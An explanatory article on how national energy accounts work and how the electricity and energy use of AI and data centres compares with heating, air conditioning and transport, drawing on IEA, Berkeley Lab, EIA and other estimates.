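# How AI's energy use compares with heating, cooling and transport

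## What is a national energy budget, and where does AI appear in it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and image generators run mostly in data centres, buildings full of computers that store data and run software. Data centres use a small but fast-growing share of the world's electricity. Governments, grid operators and journalists often compare this with the energy people use for heating, cooling and travel. They rely on national energy accounts, or energy budgets, which statistical offices compile every year. An energy budget shows how much energy a country obtained, how much it lost on the way to users, and who used the rest.

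### How statisticians build the account

The method is much the same everywhere. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/264* (2024) contains the binding definitions, in its amended annexes to the law on energy statistics.

Statisticians first calculate a country's energy supply by adding imports to the fuel and power it produces, subtracting exports, and adjusting for changes in stored fuel. They list fuel for international shipping and flights separately, so the kerosene for a flight from Paris to New York does not appear in France's transport sector.

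Statisticians then make several subtractions. Power stations turn coal and gas into electricity and lose much of the energy as waste heat. Refineries turn crude oil into petrol. Mines, refineries and power plants use some energy to run themselves, and wires and pipes lose a little more. Factories make some oil and gas into plastics and other materials instead of burning it. What remains is final energy, the energy that reaches users. Statisticians also add up consumption from the users' end, and they list any gap between the two totals as a "statistical difference".

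In the EU in 2024, transport used 32.3% of final energy, households 26.0%, industry 24.5%, services 13.5%, and farming, forestry and fishing 3.6%, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Renewables account for 8.7 per cent of services sector energy consumption* (2026). Services covers public and private premises such as shops, offices, schools, hospitals and hotels.

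Some energy uses fall in sectors a newcomer might not expect. Petrol for the family car counts under transport rather than households, and heating for a railway station counts under services rather than transport. The budget further divides household energy by end use (the purpose it serves) into space heating, space cooling, water heating, cooking, lighting and appliances, and a remainder that includes saunas and lawn mowers.

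Comparing AI with heating and transport is slightly awkward because they are different kinds of category. Transport is a sector, while heating is an end use found in homes, shops and factories. AI is neither, and it has no line of its own in a national energy budget.

### Power, energy and their units

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and energy is power multiplied by time. A 2-kilowatt (kW) heater uses 6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in three hours. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh), over the 8,760 hours of a year.

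Different offices publish in different units, but all of them convert into one another.

| Unit | In TWh | In joules | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilowatt-hour (kWh) | one billionth | 3.6 million | household bills |
| Petajoule (PJ) | 0.278 | 10¹⁵ | Eurostat |
| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | 1 | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | a country's electricity |
| Exajoule (EJ) | 278 | 10¹⁸ | world totals |
| Quad (quadrillion British thermal units) | 293 | 1.055 × 10¹⁸ | US accounts |

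News stories about data centres tend to mix power and energy. For instance, the Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) reports that EU data centre capacity, which is a measure of power, will grow from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 gigawatts by 2030. Data centres drawing all 12 gigawatts continuously would use about 105 TWh of energy in a year. The European Commission's *In focus* (2025) estimates that they used 70 TWh in 2024. The years differ, but presumably the main reason for the gap is that most sites run below capacity.

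### Primary, final and useful energy

A kilowatt-hour can also mean different things depending on the stage at which it is counted. Primary energy is energy in the form people first obtain it, such as coal from the mine, crude oil from the well or sunlight on a panel. Final energy is what reaches the user, such as petrol in the tank or electricity at the meter. Useful energy is the heat, cooling, motion or light the user gets after losses in the boiler, engine or lamp.

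Heating and driving are two everyday examples of the difference. A gas boiler can warm the same room as a heat pump, which is an electric machine that moves heat from the outdoor air or ground into the building. A petrol car can drive the same kilometre as an electric car.

| | Useful (kWh) | Final (kWh) | Primary (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, gas boiler | 9 | 10 of gas | 10 |
| Room, heat pump | 9 | 3 of electricity | 6 |
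| One kilometre, petrol car | 0.15 | 0.6 of petrol | 0.7 |
| One kilometre, electric car | 0.15 | 0.2 of electricity | 0.4 |

These figures are round-number assumptions, not measurements. The boiler turns 90% of the energy in its gas into heat in the room. The heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity because it collects the other two outdoors, and the table doesn't count that outdoor heat. The petrol car turns a quarter of the energy in its fuel into motion, and the electric car three quarters of the electricity it takes from the socket. A gas-fired power station and the grid together deliver half of the fuel's energy to the meter. Refining and delivery use about a seventh of the energy in the crude oil, while gas arrives without loss.

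EcoPortal's *La AIE propone medir la energía útil* (2026) puts electric cars at two to four times the efficiency of combustion cars, so the electric car's threefold advantage is in the middle of that range.

The primary column depends heavily on the source of the electricity. Statisticians usually record a wind turbine's output unadjusted, so with wind power in place of gas, the heat pump's primary energy would be about 3 kWh. Under another convention, they credit the turbine with the fuel that a fossil plant would have burnt, which brings the figure back up to 6 kWh. The climate researcher Peters (2026) concedes the ambiguity but compares it to a choice of units, harmless as long as nobody mixes them. Peters also defends primary energy against critics who would drop it, because carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel and any estimate of emissions has to start with that fuel.

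In *Useful energy demand (IEA)*, energy analyst van der Leun (2026) quotes estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy data, that the world used 670 EJ of primary energy in 2025, which yielded about 470 EJ of final energy and around 275 EJ of useful energy. Nearly 60% of the primary energy was therefore lost before it could provide services such as heat or movement. The useful energy figure is less certain than the others because no meter records it, so the IEA has to model it from data on more than 200 kinds of equipment. It also doesn't show whether people use energy well. As van der Leun points out, all the electricity that moves a heavy electric SUV on a short trip counts as "useful", though an electric bicycle would cover the distance on a fraction of it.

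Useful energy is a poor measure for data centres. Practically all the electricity a server draws ends up as heat, but its user wants a computed result, which can't be expressed in kilowatt-hours. Final energy is therefore the most natural basis for comparing AI with heating and transport. Data centres compare somewhat less favourably on primary energy, because a gas-fired grid burns about two kilowatt-hours of gas for each kilowatt-hour of electricity they use.

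### Why a share of electricity is not a share of energy

Most of the world's heating and nearly all of its transport still rely on burning fuel in boilers, stoves and engines, while data centres run almost entirely on electricity. Measuring data centres' energy use as a percentage of total electricity therefore leaves out most of the energy used for heating and transport.

Electricity makes up 23% of the world's final energy, according to the IEA report that Das summarises in *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035* (2026). REN21, an international renewable-energy network, also puts the share at less than a quarter. The share varies a good deal between sectors. In the EU, electricity supplied 33.3% of industry's final energy in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Electricity, main energy source for industrial sector in 2024, according to Eurostat*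 (2026), and 50.6% of the energy used by services in 2022, according to Eurostat's *Final energy consumption in services* (2025).

The IEA estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Electricity makes up 23% of final energy, so data centres used roughly 0.35% of the world's final energy (1.5% of 23%).

Leaving out that step leads to errors. The Irish Times wrote that data centres accounted for 22% "of all energy consumed in the State" in 2024. That figure, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, is the share of electricity, as Irish Examiner's *Ireland’s data centres now consume more than a fifth of national electricity* (2025) correctly reports. If electricity makes up about the same share of energy use in Ireland as it does worldwide, data centres' share of all energy is nearer 5%, which is still remarkable for one kind of building.

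Electricity provides more useful energy per unit than fuel does. EcoPortal, citing the IEA, reports that electricity makes up 23% of final energy but provides more than 35% of useful energy. These figures imply that equipment turns roughly nine tenths of delivered electricity into useful energy, compared with only about half of other delivered energy. Final energy therefore makes fuel-burning uses look bigger than the service they provide.

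It also means that data centres' share can change even if their own consumption stays the same. If a country replaced every gas boiler with a heat pump, its final energy use would fall, because 3 kWh of electricity would provide as much heat as 10 kWh of gas, but its electricity use would rise. Data centres would then account for a larger share of the country's energy and a smaller share of its electricity.

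### What a data centre contains

According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, servers, the computers that process and store data, use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average. All servers have general-purpose processors, and some also have accelerators, specialised chips that do the intensive calculations needed to train and run AI models. Separate storage systems use around 5% of the electricity, and the switches and routers that connect everything use up to another 5%.

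Cooling's share of electricity use varies most, from about 7% in an efficient hyperscale data centre (a very large site run by a cloud company) to more than 30% in some less efficient data centres that ordinary companies run for themselves. The rest of the building contains lighting, offices, and batteries and backup generators that operators rarely use.

Statisticians assign energy to whoever uses it, so they count the energy for cooling a data centre as part of the data centre's own use. The cooling is needed only because the chips give off heat. On the same principle, a supermarket's freezers count towards retail. The "space cooling" category in household accounts covers only dwellings, so it excludes data centre chillers.

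### Where official statistics put AI

In the EU's scheme, data centres have a line within commercial and public services, next to lines for education, hospitals and retail. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/132* (2022), which introduced a finer breakdown of services, already included this line. The European Commission defines a data centre as a structure or group of structures that houses and operates computers for storing, processing or distributing data, together with "related activities". The other lines all correspond to codes in the EU's classification of industries, while this one describes a kind of building. For example, a bank's own server hall fits the definition of a data centre but is also part of a banking business.

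Data centres can use enough electricity to noticeably change a sector's energy mix. In Ireland, electricity made up 70% of the energy that services used in 2023, but would have made up 60% without data centres, according to *Share of electricity in total consumption* from Odyssee-Mure, a European energy-efficiency database.

In the United States, by contrast, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, models servers as part of the commercial sector and puts standalone data centres in a category called "other buildings". The EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) presents server electricity separately from other office computing, a division the agency introduced in its 2026 outlook. Servers used 7% of commercial electricity in 2025, but that figure excludes their cooling and ventilation, which the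 EIA counts under those end uses in the same sector. The server figure is therefore not directly comparable with an IEA total for whole data centres.

None of these lines shows AI separately, because the same data centre may run a chatbot, a payroll system and a video service. The nearest proxy is electricity use at AI-focused data centres, which are built mainly around accelerators. It grew by 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

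Some of AI's energy use is also counted outside data centres. A model that runs on a laptop at home adds to household electricity use. The energy used to make chips counts as industrial use, under computer and electronic products. When a data centre generates its own power from gas, EU statisticians record the gas under transformation, as they would for any power station, and the electricity as final use by the data centre.

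A line in the scheme can still contain poor data. Detailed reporting on services became mandatory in the EU only with the 2022 data, and Spain, Cyprus, Romania and Finland were fully exempt for that year, according to Eurostat. Some countries record a commercial tenant's energy use under real estate, the landlord's business, so a server room in a rented office could easily be counted there. Data centres also report energy indicators to a European database under a separate European Commission rule. But in late 2025 the Commission acknowledged that it lacked precise data on their consumption, so it took its 70 TWh figure from the IEA. If that figure is right, data centres use about 5% of all the energy that EU services use.

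American statisticians are at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the EIA (2026) began voluntary pilot surveys, for which it had identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area. In November it proposed an annual survey of every data centre of 1 megawatt or more. This would involve about 1,400 filers, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), and comments are open until 26 January 2027. For now, national totals come from models such as the one in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), produced at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The model's input data came from commercial research firms.

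## How much energy do AI and data centres use?

The world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% from 416 TWh in 2024, according to the IEA's April 2026 report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. Consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Data centres in the United States used 224 TWh, nearly half of the world total.

The IEA estimates data centres' electricity use at slightly more than 1.5% of the world total. The world's final energy consumption in 2025 was about 130,600 TWh (470 EJ), of which data centres used 0.37%.

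The IEA's 485 TWh is a modelled estimate, not a metered total, and other models give different results. The market-research firm Gartner (2026) estimates 447 TWh for 2025, 8% below the IEA's figure. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)* from the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), a think tank, gives a figure equivalent to 593 TWh a year, 22% above the IEA's. The estimates differ mostly because some researchers start from equipment shipments, some from individual buildings and others from power capacity.

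### Estimates from equipment shipments

Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) build their US estimate from the equipment up. Their June 2026 update uses a five-step method.

1. They buy data on yearly deliveries from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market-research firm. For 2024 they use 5.9 million servers and just over seven million accelerators.
2. They assign the accelerators to servers, typically two, four or eight graphics chips to each. This gives more than 1.5 million new accelerated servers in 2024.
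3. They work out how many servers are still running by assuming an average life of 5 years for accelerated servers and 5.7 years for the rest. The result for 2024 is 30.9 million servers, of which 4.2 million had accelerators.
4. They estimate the average power that each type of server draws over a year.
5. They add storage and network equipment, then multiply by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. The US average was 1.45 in 2024, so every 100 kWh for computing came with another 45 kWh, mostly for cooling.

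The total for 2024 is 192 TWh. Smith and colleagues expect it to grow by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, to about 234 and 302 TWh. Even the 2025 figure is partly a forecast, because their shipment data stop at the third quarter.

The fourth step has the thinnest evidence behind it. The formula is simple:

average power = (operating power × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))

Utilisation is the amount of work a server does over the year as a fraction of its maximum. A hypothetical AI server might draw 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle. At 20% utilisation it would average 3.2 kW, half of which it draws while idle. At 80% it would average 6.8 kW. The same server can use about twice as much electricity depending on its utilisation, which operators rarely publish.

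Smith and colleagues assume 80% utilisation for servers that train AI models. For servers that run finished models, they assumed 40% in their previous edition but now use much lower values, which reach only 20% by 2030. They changed this after industry experts explained that operators install enough servers for the busiest hours, so many are nearly idle the rest of the time. Experts disagree about how much power idle servers use. Laboratory measurements suggest 20% of a server's maximum, and an engineer at a chip company agreed, but others thought it could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. Setting both idle power and utilisation for running models at 30% raises the team's projection for 2030 by a fifth.

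The shipment data are also imperfect, because analysts estimate sales revenue first and convert it into numbers of chips using modelled prices. This is hardest for the custom chips that companies such as Google design for themselves. IDC has only a world total for those chips, so Smith and colleagues assume that they all go to the United States. This probably makes the US total slightly too high, because Google also offers computing time on its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

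Estimates for past years can change too. Berkeley Lab's previous edition estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The new growth rate for 2024 implies a lower figure for 2023, about 168 TWh, mainly because IDC has since lowered its count of graphics chips. Papers published in 2026 still quote the old figure, including *TokWatt*, which describes a database of AI energy estimates.

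The IEA applies Berkeley Lab's method to the whole world. Its US figure for 2024 is 183 TWh, only 5% below Berkeley Lab's. Both teams use the same kind of model and buy data from some of the same firms, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The IEA has less data outside the United States, so it uses US estimates of how long servers last and how heavily they are used, and it divides equipment among countries partly by a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption.

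### Estimates from individual buildings

For *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a Harvard-led team (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) started with a commercial list of 675 hyperscale sites instead of shipment data, and checked the sites against maps and satellite images. They could establish the floor area of 403 sites and had the power capacity of 397 of those. They estimated the capacity of the other six from floor area, climate and region.

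The 403 sites have an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts each, or about 16.1 gigawatts in total. Running at full power for a year, they would use 141 TWh. The researchers assume an average draw of 58% of capacity, which gives 82 TWh for the twelve months from May 2024 to April 2025. Other plausible averages, from 48% to 70%, give totals of 68 to 99 TWh.

This method is good at showing where the electricity is used. Virginia alone accounts for about 21 TWh, a quarter of the total. But the 82 TWh total covers only the hyperscale data centres that the team could verify. Guidi and colleagues estimate they captured 56–82% of US hyperscale consumption, so their result is compatible with Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh for all types of data centre.

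The study's percentage depends on the national total used. It gives 82 TWh as 1.8% of US electricity, which implies a total of about 4,550 TWh. Berkeley Lab's share implies about 4,090 TWh, which would raise the same data centres' share to 2.0%. The published version, which appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in November, keeps both of the study's figures, according to Edwards (2026), in *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*. Its estimate of carbon dioxide emissions is 25.7 million tonnes, down from 45 million in the June preprint.

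### Estimates from power capacity

Property developers and grid companies describe data centres by capacity, the most power they can draw, but data centres draw far less than this on average. Operators keep spare equipment in case something fails, and they fill new buildings with servers gradually. In the IEA's tables, the world had 114 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and used 48% of it on average. Multiplying the full 114 gigawatts by the hours in a year would give about 1,000 TWh, twice the IEA's estimate of the energy used.

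IDCA reports its results in gigawatts, with 67.7 for the world and 29.2 for the United States. In July it put US consumption at 256 TWh (Storrow, 2026, *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*), which is what 29.2 gigawatts would use running all year. So the gigawatt figure is either an average draw or a capacity that IDCA treats as fully used. An average draw fits better with the IEA's US total, which is equivalent to an average of 25.6 gigawatts from an installed capacity of 52.

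IDCA draws on public reports, including the IEA's, and on private information from governments and operators. It attributes its higher US total to small, inefficient server rooms that it says other estimates miss. This is very unlikely to explain the whole difference, because models based on shipments start from the number of servers sold, whatever size of room they end up in. To account for the rest, small rooms would have to need much more cooling than those models allow for.

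IDCA's and the IEA's estimates differ more for individual regions than for the world. IDCA's 18.5 gigawatts for Europe come to 162 TWh a year, more than double the IEA's 72 TWh. For China, IDCA's estimate is the lower one, at 74 TWh to the IEA's 117 TWh. IDCA concedes that neither the Chinese government nor the big Chinese companies are open about energy use, and it has raised its China estimate by "a couple of gigawatts" since 2025, to 8.5 gigawatts.

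### Why published US shares range from 4.5% to 7%

News reports and papers from 2026 give quite different figures for the share of US electricity that data centres use "now".

The lowest common figure is "roughly 4.5 percent", from a photo caption in Marshall (2026), *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*. But the Berkeley Lab update that the article covers gives 4.7% for 2024. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, gives 4% to 5% "today" in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), based on data centre capacity in each state. *AI for AI* (2026), a Princeton University paper, cites 4.8% for 2025. IDCA's figure is 6%.

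The highest figure, 7%, comes from The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*, which credits it to another IEA publication, the *Global Energy Review*. That is hard to reconcile with the IEA's own estimate of 224 TWh for US data centres, since 7% of US electricity in 2025 was about 290 TWh.

The table below puts the estimates on a common base to show how much they really differ. Berkeley Lab's figures imply that the US used about 4,090 TWh of electricity in 2024. US demand grew by 2.1% in 2025, according to The Deep Dive, and the last column assumes the same growth in 2026.

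| Estimate | Year | Data centres (TWh) | Published share | Share on common base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 2024 | 192 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| *AI for AI* | 2025 | over 200 | 4.8% | at least 4.8% |
| IEA | 2025 | 224 | – | 5.4% |
| Smith and colleagues | 2025 | 234 | – | 5.6% |
| IDCA | "now" (2026 report) | 256 | 6% | 6.1% |
| Smith and colleagues | 2026 | 302 | – | 7.1% |

Published estimates differ mainly because they cover different years. Berkeley Lab's model alone gives 4.7% for 2024 and about 7% for 2026, which spans nearly the whole published range. A journalist who quotes the figure for the last complete year as current will be well out of date, because a forecast for the current year is about 50% higher.

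Much of the remaining difference between estimates comes from what they count and which national total they use. Berkeley Lab leaves out cryptocurrency mining, which some people would count as a data centre activity. EPRI gives its shares for 2030 as a percentage of electricity generated (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026, *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*), and presumably calculates its current share the same way. Generation is a little higher than consumption, so these shares are slightly smaller than shares of consumption would be. The best-documented estimates support a figure of about 5.5% for 2025.

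### How much of this is AI?

Estimates of AI's share use hardware as a proxy. The IEA counts all the electricity that AI-focused data centres use. It expects their consumption to more than triple between 2025 and 2030, to about 465 TWh, so they used at most about 155 TWh in 2025. That upper limit is just under a third of all data centre electricity, about 0.5% of the world's electricity and 0.12% of its final energy.

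AI accounts for a much larger share of the growth in data centres' electricity use than of the total. If AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, 50% more than the year before, their use rose by about 52 TWh, three quarters of the increase for all data centres. Electricity use at other data centres grew by about 5%.

Gartner expects servers optimised for AI to use 31% of data centre electricity in 2026, as *TokWatt* reports, or about 175 TWh of a forecast 565 TWh. This is close to the IEA's proportion, but that figure is for a different year and is based on AI-focused buildings rather than AI servers. Those buildings also contain ordinary servers, and some AI servers are in other buildings.

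Either count could overstate or understate AI's energy use. Some AI models run on servers without accelerators, and Smith and colleagues include a separate category for these. Accelerators also do scientific computing unrelated to AI. "AI" in these estimates covers much more than chatbots, including the systems that rank search results and recommend videos. The Harvard-led study doesn't separate AI from other uses, because operators don't publish what each site is used for. AI used roughly a third of data centre electricity in 2025, but the size of the error in that estimate is unknown.

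The split between training models and running them is even less certain. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of the power drawn by US AI servers in 2024 and that its share will fall to about 20% by 2030. They base this on information from Omdia, another market-research firm, rather than on measurements. The IEA agrees on the direction and writes that the balance "has already shifted decisively" towards running models. This makes sense because a company trains a model for a limited period but has to keep servers ready for users around the clock for as long as it offers the model.

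### What companies disclose

The largest technology companies publish incomplete yearly totals for their electricity use. According to the IEA, Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than the year before and about a quarter of the world's data centre consumption. The IEA estimated the figure for Amazon's cloud business from its water use. When the IEA published these figures in April 2026, none of the four companies had yet reported for 2025. The totals also combine AI with the companies' other computing.

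A typical text request uses little energy, according to figures from Google and OpenAI, and text requests account for a small share of the electricity data centres use. The IEA calculates that 10 billion requests a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would use about 3.6 TWh a year if each used 1 watt-hour, a high estimate. That is less than 1% of data centre electricity and about 2% of what AI-focused data centres may have used in 2025.

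The rest must go to heavier work, such as training, generating video, running AI agents on long tasks, and business uses that don't appear in public statistics. None of the companies that published a figure per request has said how it expects to divide its planned capacity among these uses. Companies that design their own chips also rarely reveal how many they install, so one of the main inputs to the shipment models is a guess.

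## How does AI compare with heating, cooling and transport in the United States?

US data centres used about 224 TWh of electricity in 2025, probably a little less than American homes used for air conditioning. Data centres use more electricity than home heating does, and about nine times as much as electric cars. But most heating and nearly all driving run on fuel. Once fuel is included, home heating uses about five times as much energy as data centres, and cars and light trucks use about twenty times as much. AI probably accounts for a little under a third of the data centre total.

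Each row in the table uses the latest available year. The last three columns are calculated from round-number assumptions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Use | Year | Electricity (TWh) | Final (quads) | Primary (quads) | Useful (quads) | CO₂ (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 2025 | 224 | 0.76 | 1.9 | 0.5* | 80 |
| AI alone (rough) | 2025 | 60–70 | 0.2 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.2* | 20–25 |
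| Home air conditioning | 2020 | 254 | 0.87 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 90 |
| Home space heating | 2020 | 161 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 250 |
| Home water heating | 2020 | about 160 | 1.7 | 2.6 | up to 1.6 | 120 |
| Cars and light trucks | 2022 | 24† | 15.0 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 1,000 |
| Aviation | 2022 | about 0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 230 |
| Chemical manufacturing, electricity only | 2022 | 150 | 0.5 | 1.3 | – | 50 |

\* Electricity that reaches the computing equipment, the nearest equivalent to useful energy.
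† A more recent figure than the rest of the row.

### Where the figures come from

**Data centres.** The 224 TWh is the IEA's estimate. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, also uses it. EIA's figure of 7% of commercial electricity covers only servers. EIA's *Use of electricity* gives commercial sales of 1.49 trillion kWh in 2025, so servers used about 104 TWh. If servers take 60% of a data centre's electricity, data centres used about 174 TWh in total, well below the other estimates for 2025.

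Smith and colleagues give AI servers' share of US data centre electricity only for 2030, when they expect it to be 55%. Two rough methods put AI's use in 2025 at about 60 to 70 TWh. The first applies the worldwide share, just under a third, to US data centres' 224 TWh, which gives about 70 TWh. The second starts from the 4.2 million servers with accelerators running in 2024. Those with custom chips drew 950 watts on average. If that were the average for all 4.2 million, they would have used 35 TWh, or 40 TWh with cooling and other overheads, which add only about 15% in data centres that serve AI. Growth of 50%, the worldwide rate for AI-focused data centres, brings this to 60 TWh in 2025. Neither method is precise. For example, servers with eight graphics chips draw considerably more than 950 watts.

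**Homes.** EIA estimated from its 2020 household survey that the country's 123.5 million occupied homes used 4,026 trillion Btu for space heating, 1,737 trillion for water heating and 866 trillion for air conditioning. A trillion Btu is a thousandth of a quad, or 0.293 TWh. The survey leaves out second homes and wood fuel, so it slightly understates energy use for heating.

The figure for electric heating, 11.0% of household electricity, comes from *AI Data Centers vs. American Industry*, an online compilation of government statistics. It is consistent with EIA's tables, which show that homes that heat mainly with electricity used 146 TWh for heating. Portable heaters in other homes could easily account for the rest. For water heating, EIA's *Detailed household site electricity end-use consumption, part 1* gives an average of 9.23 million Btu per home with an electric water heater. The table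 assumes that all 61 million homes without gas heating have one, and that no other homes do.

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Energy Use by Mode 2022* attributes 60.3% of US transport's 24.8 quads to light-duty vehicles, or 15.0 quads. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* puts all US transport at 27 quads in 2025, and Penn State's *11.3 Types of Transportation* puts the light-duty share at about 52%, which together give about 14 quads. These estimates can be checked against US petrol use, which was 136.7 billion gallons in 2025, according to EIA's *Use of gasoline*. At 125,000 Btu a gallon, that is 17.1 quads, most of it for cars and light trucks.

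Jet fuel made up 12% of transport energy in 2022, according to EIA, which is about 3.2 quads if the total was close to 27. The 150 TWh for chemical plants, also from the online compilation, excludes the gas and oil they use. Manufacturing as a whole used about 19 quads of electricity and fuels, judging by figures in He, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*.

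### Converting data centre electricity to the other three bases

The conversion is easiest to follow with Berkeley Lab's original estimate of 176 TWh for 2023.

1. **Electricity.** Data centres used 176 TWh, or 4.4% of US electricity.
2. **Final energy.** A quad is 293 TWh, so 176 TWh is 0.60 quads.
3. **Primary energy.** In 2022, US power plants took in 37.8 quads to deliver 13.3 quads to customers, according to EIA's *U.S. energy consumption by source and sector, 2022*. That is 2.84 units for every unit delivered, which turns 0.60 quads into 1.7. But the chart credited wind and solar farms with the fuel that a fossil plant would have burnt. Wind and solar supplied 18% of US electricity in 2025, and counting their output unadjusted lowers the ratio to about 2.5. On that basis, data centres used 1.5 quads.
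4. **Useful energy.** The nearest equivalent for a data centre is the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, about 69% of the total in 2024. That gives 0.41 quads.

By the same steps, the 224 TWh for 2025 comes to 0.76 quads of final energy, 1.9 quads of primary energy and 0.53 quads at the computing equipment.

Data centres' share of US energy use depends heavily on whether it is measured against electricity, primary energy or final energy. In 2025 they used a little over 5% of the country's electricity. The country used 96 quads of primary energy that year, according to EIA's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026), and data centres accounted for about 2% of it. US final energy use was 76 quads in 2022, and if it has changed little since, data centres used about 1% of it in 2025.

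To get primary energy for the other rows, household electricity is multiplied by the same 2.5, and petrol and jet fuel by about 1.17 to cover refining and delivery. Heating fuels are counted without adjustment. For useful energy, furnaces and boilers are assumed to turn 90% of their fuel into heat, electric heaters to turn all their electricity into heat, and air conditioners to remove three units of heat per unit of electricity. Including heat pumps would raise the figure for space heating, and including heat losses from hot-water tanks would lower the figure for water heating.

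### Do data centres use less electricity than home air conditioning?

The American Public Power Association makes this claim in a list of myths and facts about AI. It writes that data centres "currently use less electricity than residential air conditioning and commercial lighting", and gives shares of 4.4% for data centres in 2023, 4.7% for commercial lighting and 5.8% for home air conditioning. The same page puts data centre use at 224 TWh in 2025, over 5% of US electricity. By these figures, data centres have already passed commercial lighting, though not home air conditioning.

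The usual figure for home air conditioning, 254 TWh, is from 2020. Data centre estimates for 2023 and 2024 are far below it, but those for 2025 are close.

| Data centre estimate | TWh | Compared with 254 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, 2024 | 192 | 62 below |
| EIA servers, scaled up, 2025 | 174 | 80 below |
| IEA, 2025 | 224 | 30 below |
| Smith and colleagues, 2025 | 234 | 20 below |
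| IDCA, 2026 report | 256 | 2 above |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 (forecast) | 302 | 48 above |

Comparing a data centre figure for 2025 or 2026 with an air conditioning figure for 2020 is a mistake, because air conditioning has been growing too. ACHR News' *Home AC Use Climbs Along With Temperatures* reports that home air conditioning used 186 TWh in 2009, which implies growth of about 2.9% a year to 2020. At that rate, it would have reached about 290 TWh in 2025. A more cautious estimate assumes that air conditioning still takes 17.3% of household electricity, as it did in 2020. Households bought 1,510 TWh in 2025, so air conditioning would have used 261 TWh. Both results are above every estimate for data centres in 2025, including IDCA's.

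The claim was therefore very probably still true in 2025, but the estimates for 2026 are too close to tell whether it will hold. Smith and colleagues forecast that data centres will use 302 TWh, while the American Public Power Association uses a projection of 250 TWh. Air conditioning could use about 260 to 300 TWh.

EIA surveyed households again in 2024, and the results should narrow this down. The *Residential Energy Consumption Survey (RECS)* (2026) so far contains mainly housing characteristics. The figures for air conditioning and energy consumption are due in spring 2027.

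Even then, the answer will depend on how EIA estimates cooling. Sampling error is small, with a standard error of 0.66% for the 2020 total. But EIA's older page *How much electricity is used for cooling in the United States?* gives 317 TWh for homes in 2010, 70% more than the 186 TWh for 2009. Weather can't plausibly explain a jump that large, so most of it must come from a difference in method.

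The 254 TWh for air conditioning excludes the fans that blow cooled air through a house, which EIA lists separately. These fans use 1.56 million Btu a year in homes that have them, compared with 7.91 million for the air conditioner. They would add 50 TWh if every air-conditioned home had them, but the real addition is smaller because homes with window units don't have them. Data centre totals, by contrast, include the fans and pumps that cool the servers.

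Some versions of the claim refer to "air conditioning" in general, which includes commercial buildings as well as homes. Commercial buildings used 170 TWh for cooling in 2018, according to EIA's *Electricity consumption (in kilowatthours [kWh]) by end use, 2018*. Adding that to home cooling makes 424 TWh, well above even the highest data centre figure for 2026. The cooling and data centre figures overlap slightly, since some commercial cooling is for server rooms.

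The comparison also depends on the season. EIA's *Monthly household site electricity cooling consumption in the United States* (2025) shows that 77% of the electricity used for home cooling in 2020 was used from June to September. Home cooling used 64 TWh in July and 1.5 TWh in January. Data centres use electricity at a nearly constant rate, about 19 TWh a month based on a yearly total of 224 TWh. On these figures, home air conditioning uses more electricity than data centres from May to September and less in the other seven months.

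### Why heating looks small in electricity accounts

Households use more electricity for air conditioning (254 TWh) than for space heating (161 TWh). But heating uses nearly five times as much total energy, because about 86% of the energy for home heating comes from gas, oil and propane, while air conditioners run on electricity.

The homes that do heat with electricity also need less energy for it:

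| Main heating fuel | Homes (million) | Heating energy (trillion Btu) | Average per home (million Btu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 62.7 | 2,928 | 46.7 |
| Electricity | 42.6 | 498 | 11.7 |
| Fuel oil or kerosene | 4.9 | 319 | 64.6 |
| Propane | 5.2 | 265 | 50.8 |

A third of homes are heated with electricity, but they use only an eighth of the heating energy. The average gas-heated home uses four times as much energy for heating as the average electrically heated one.

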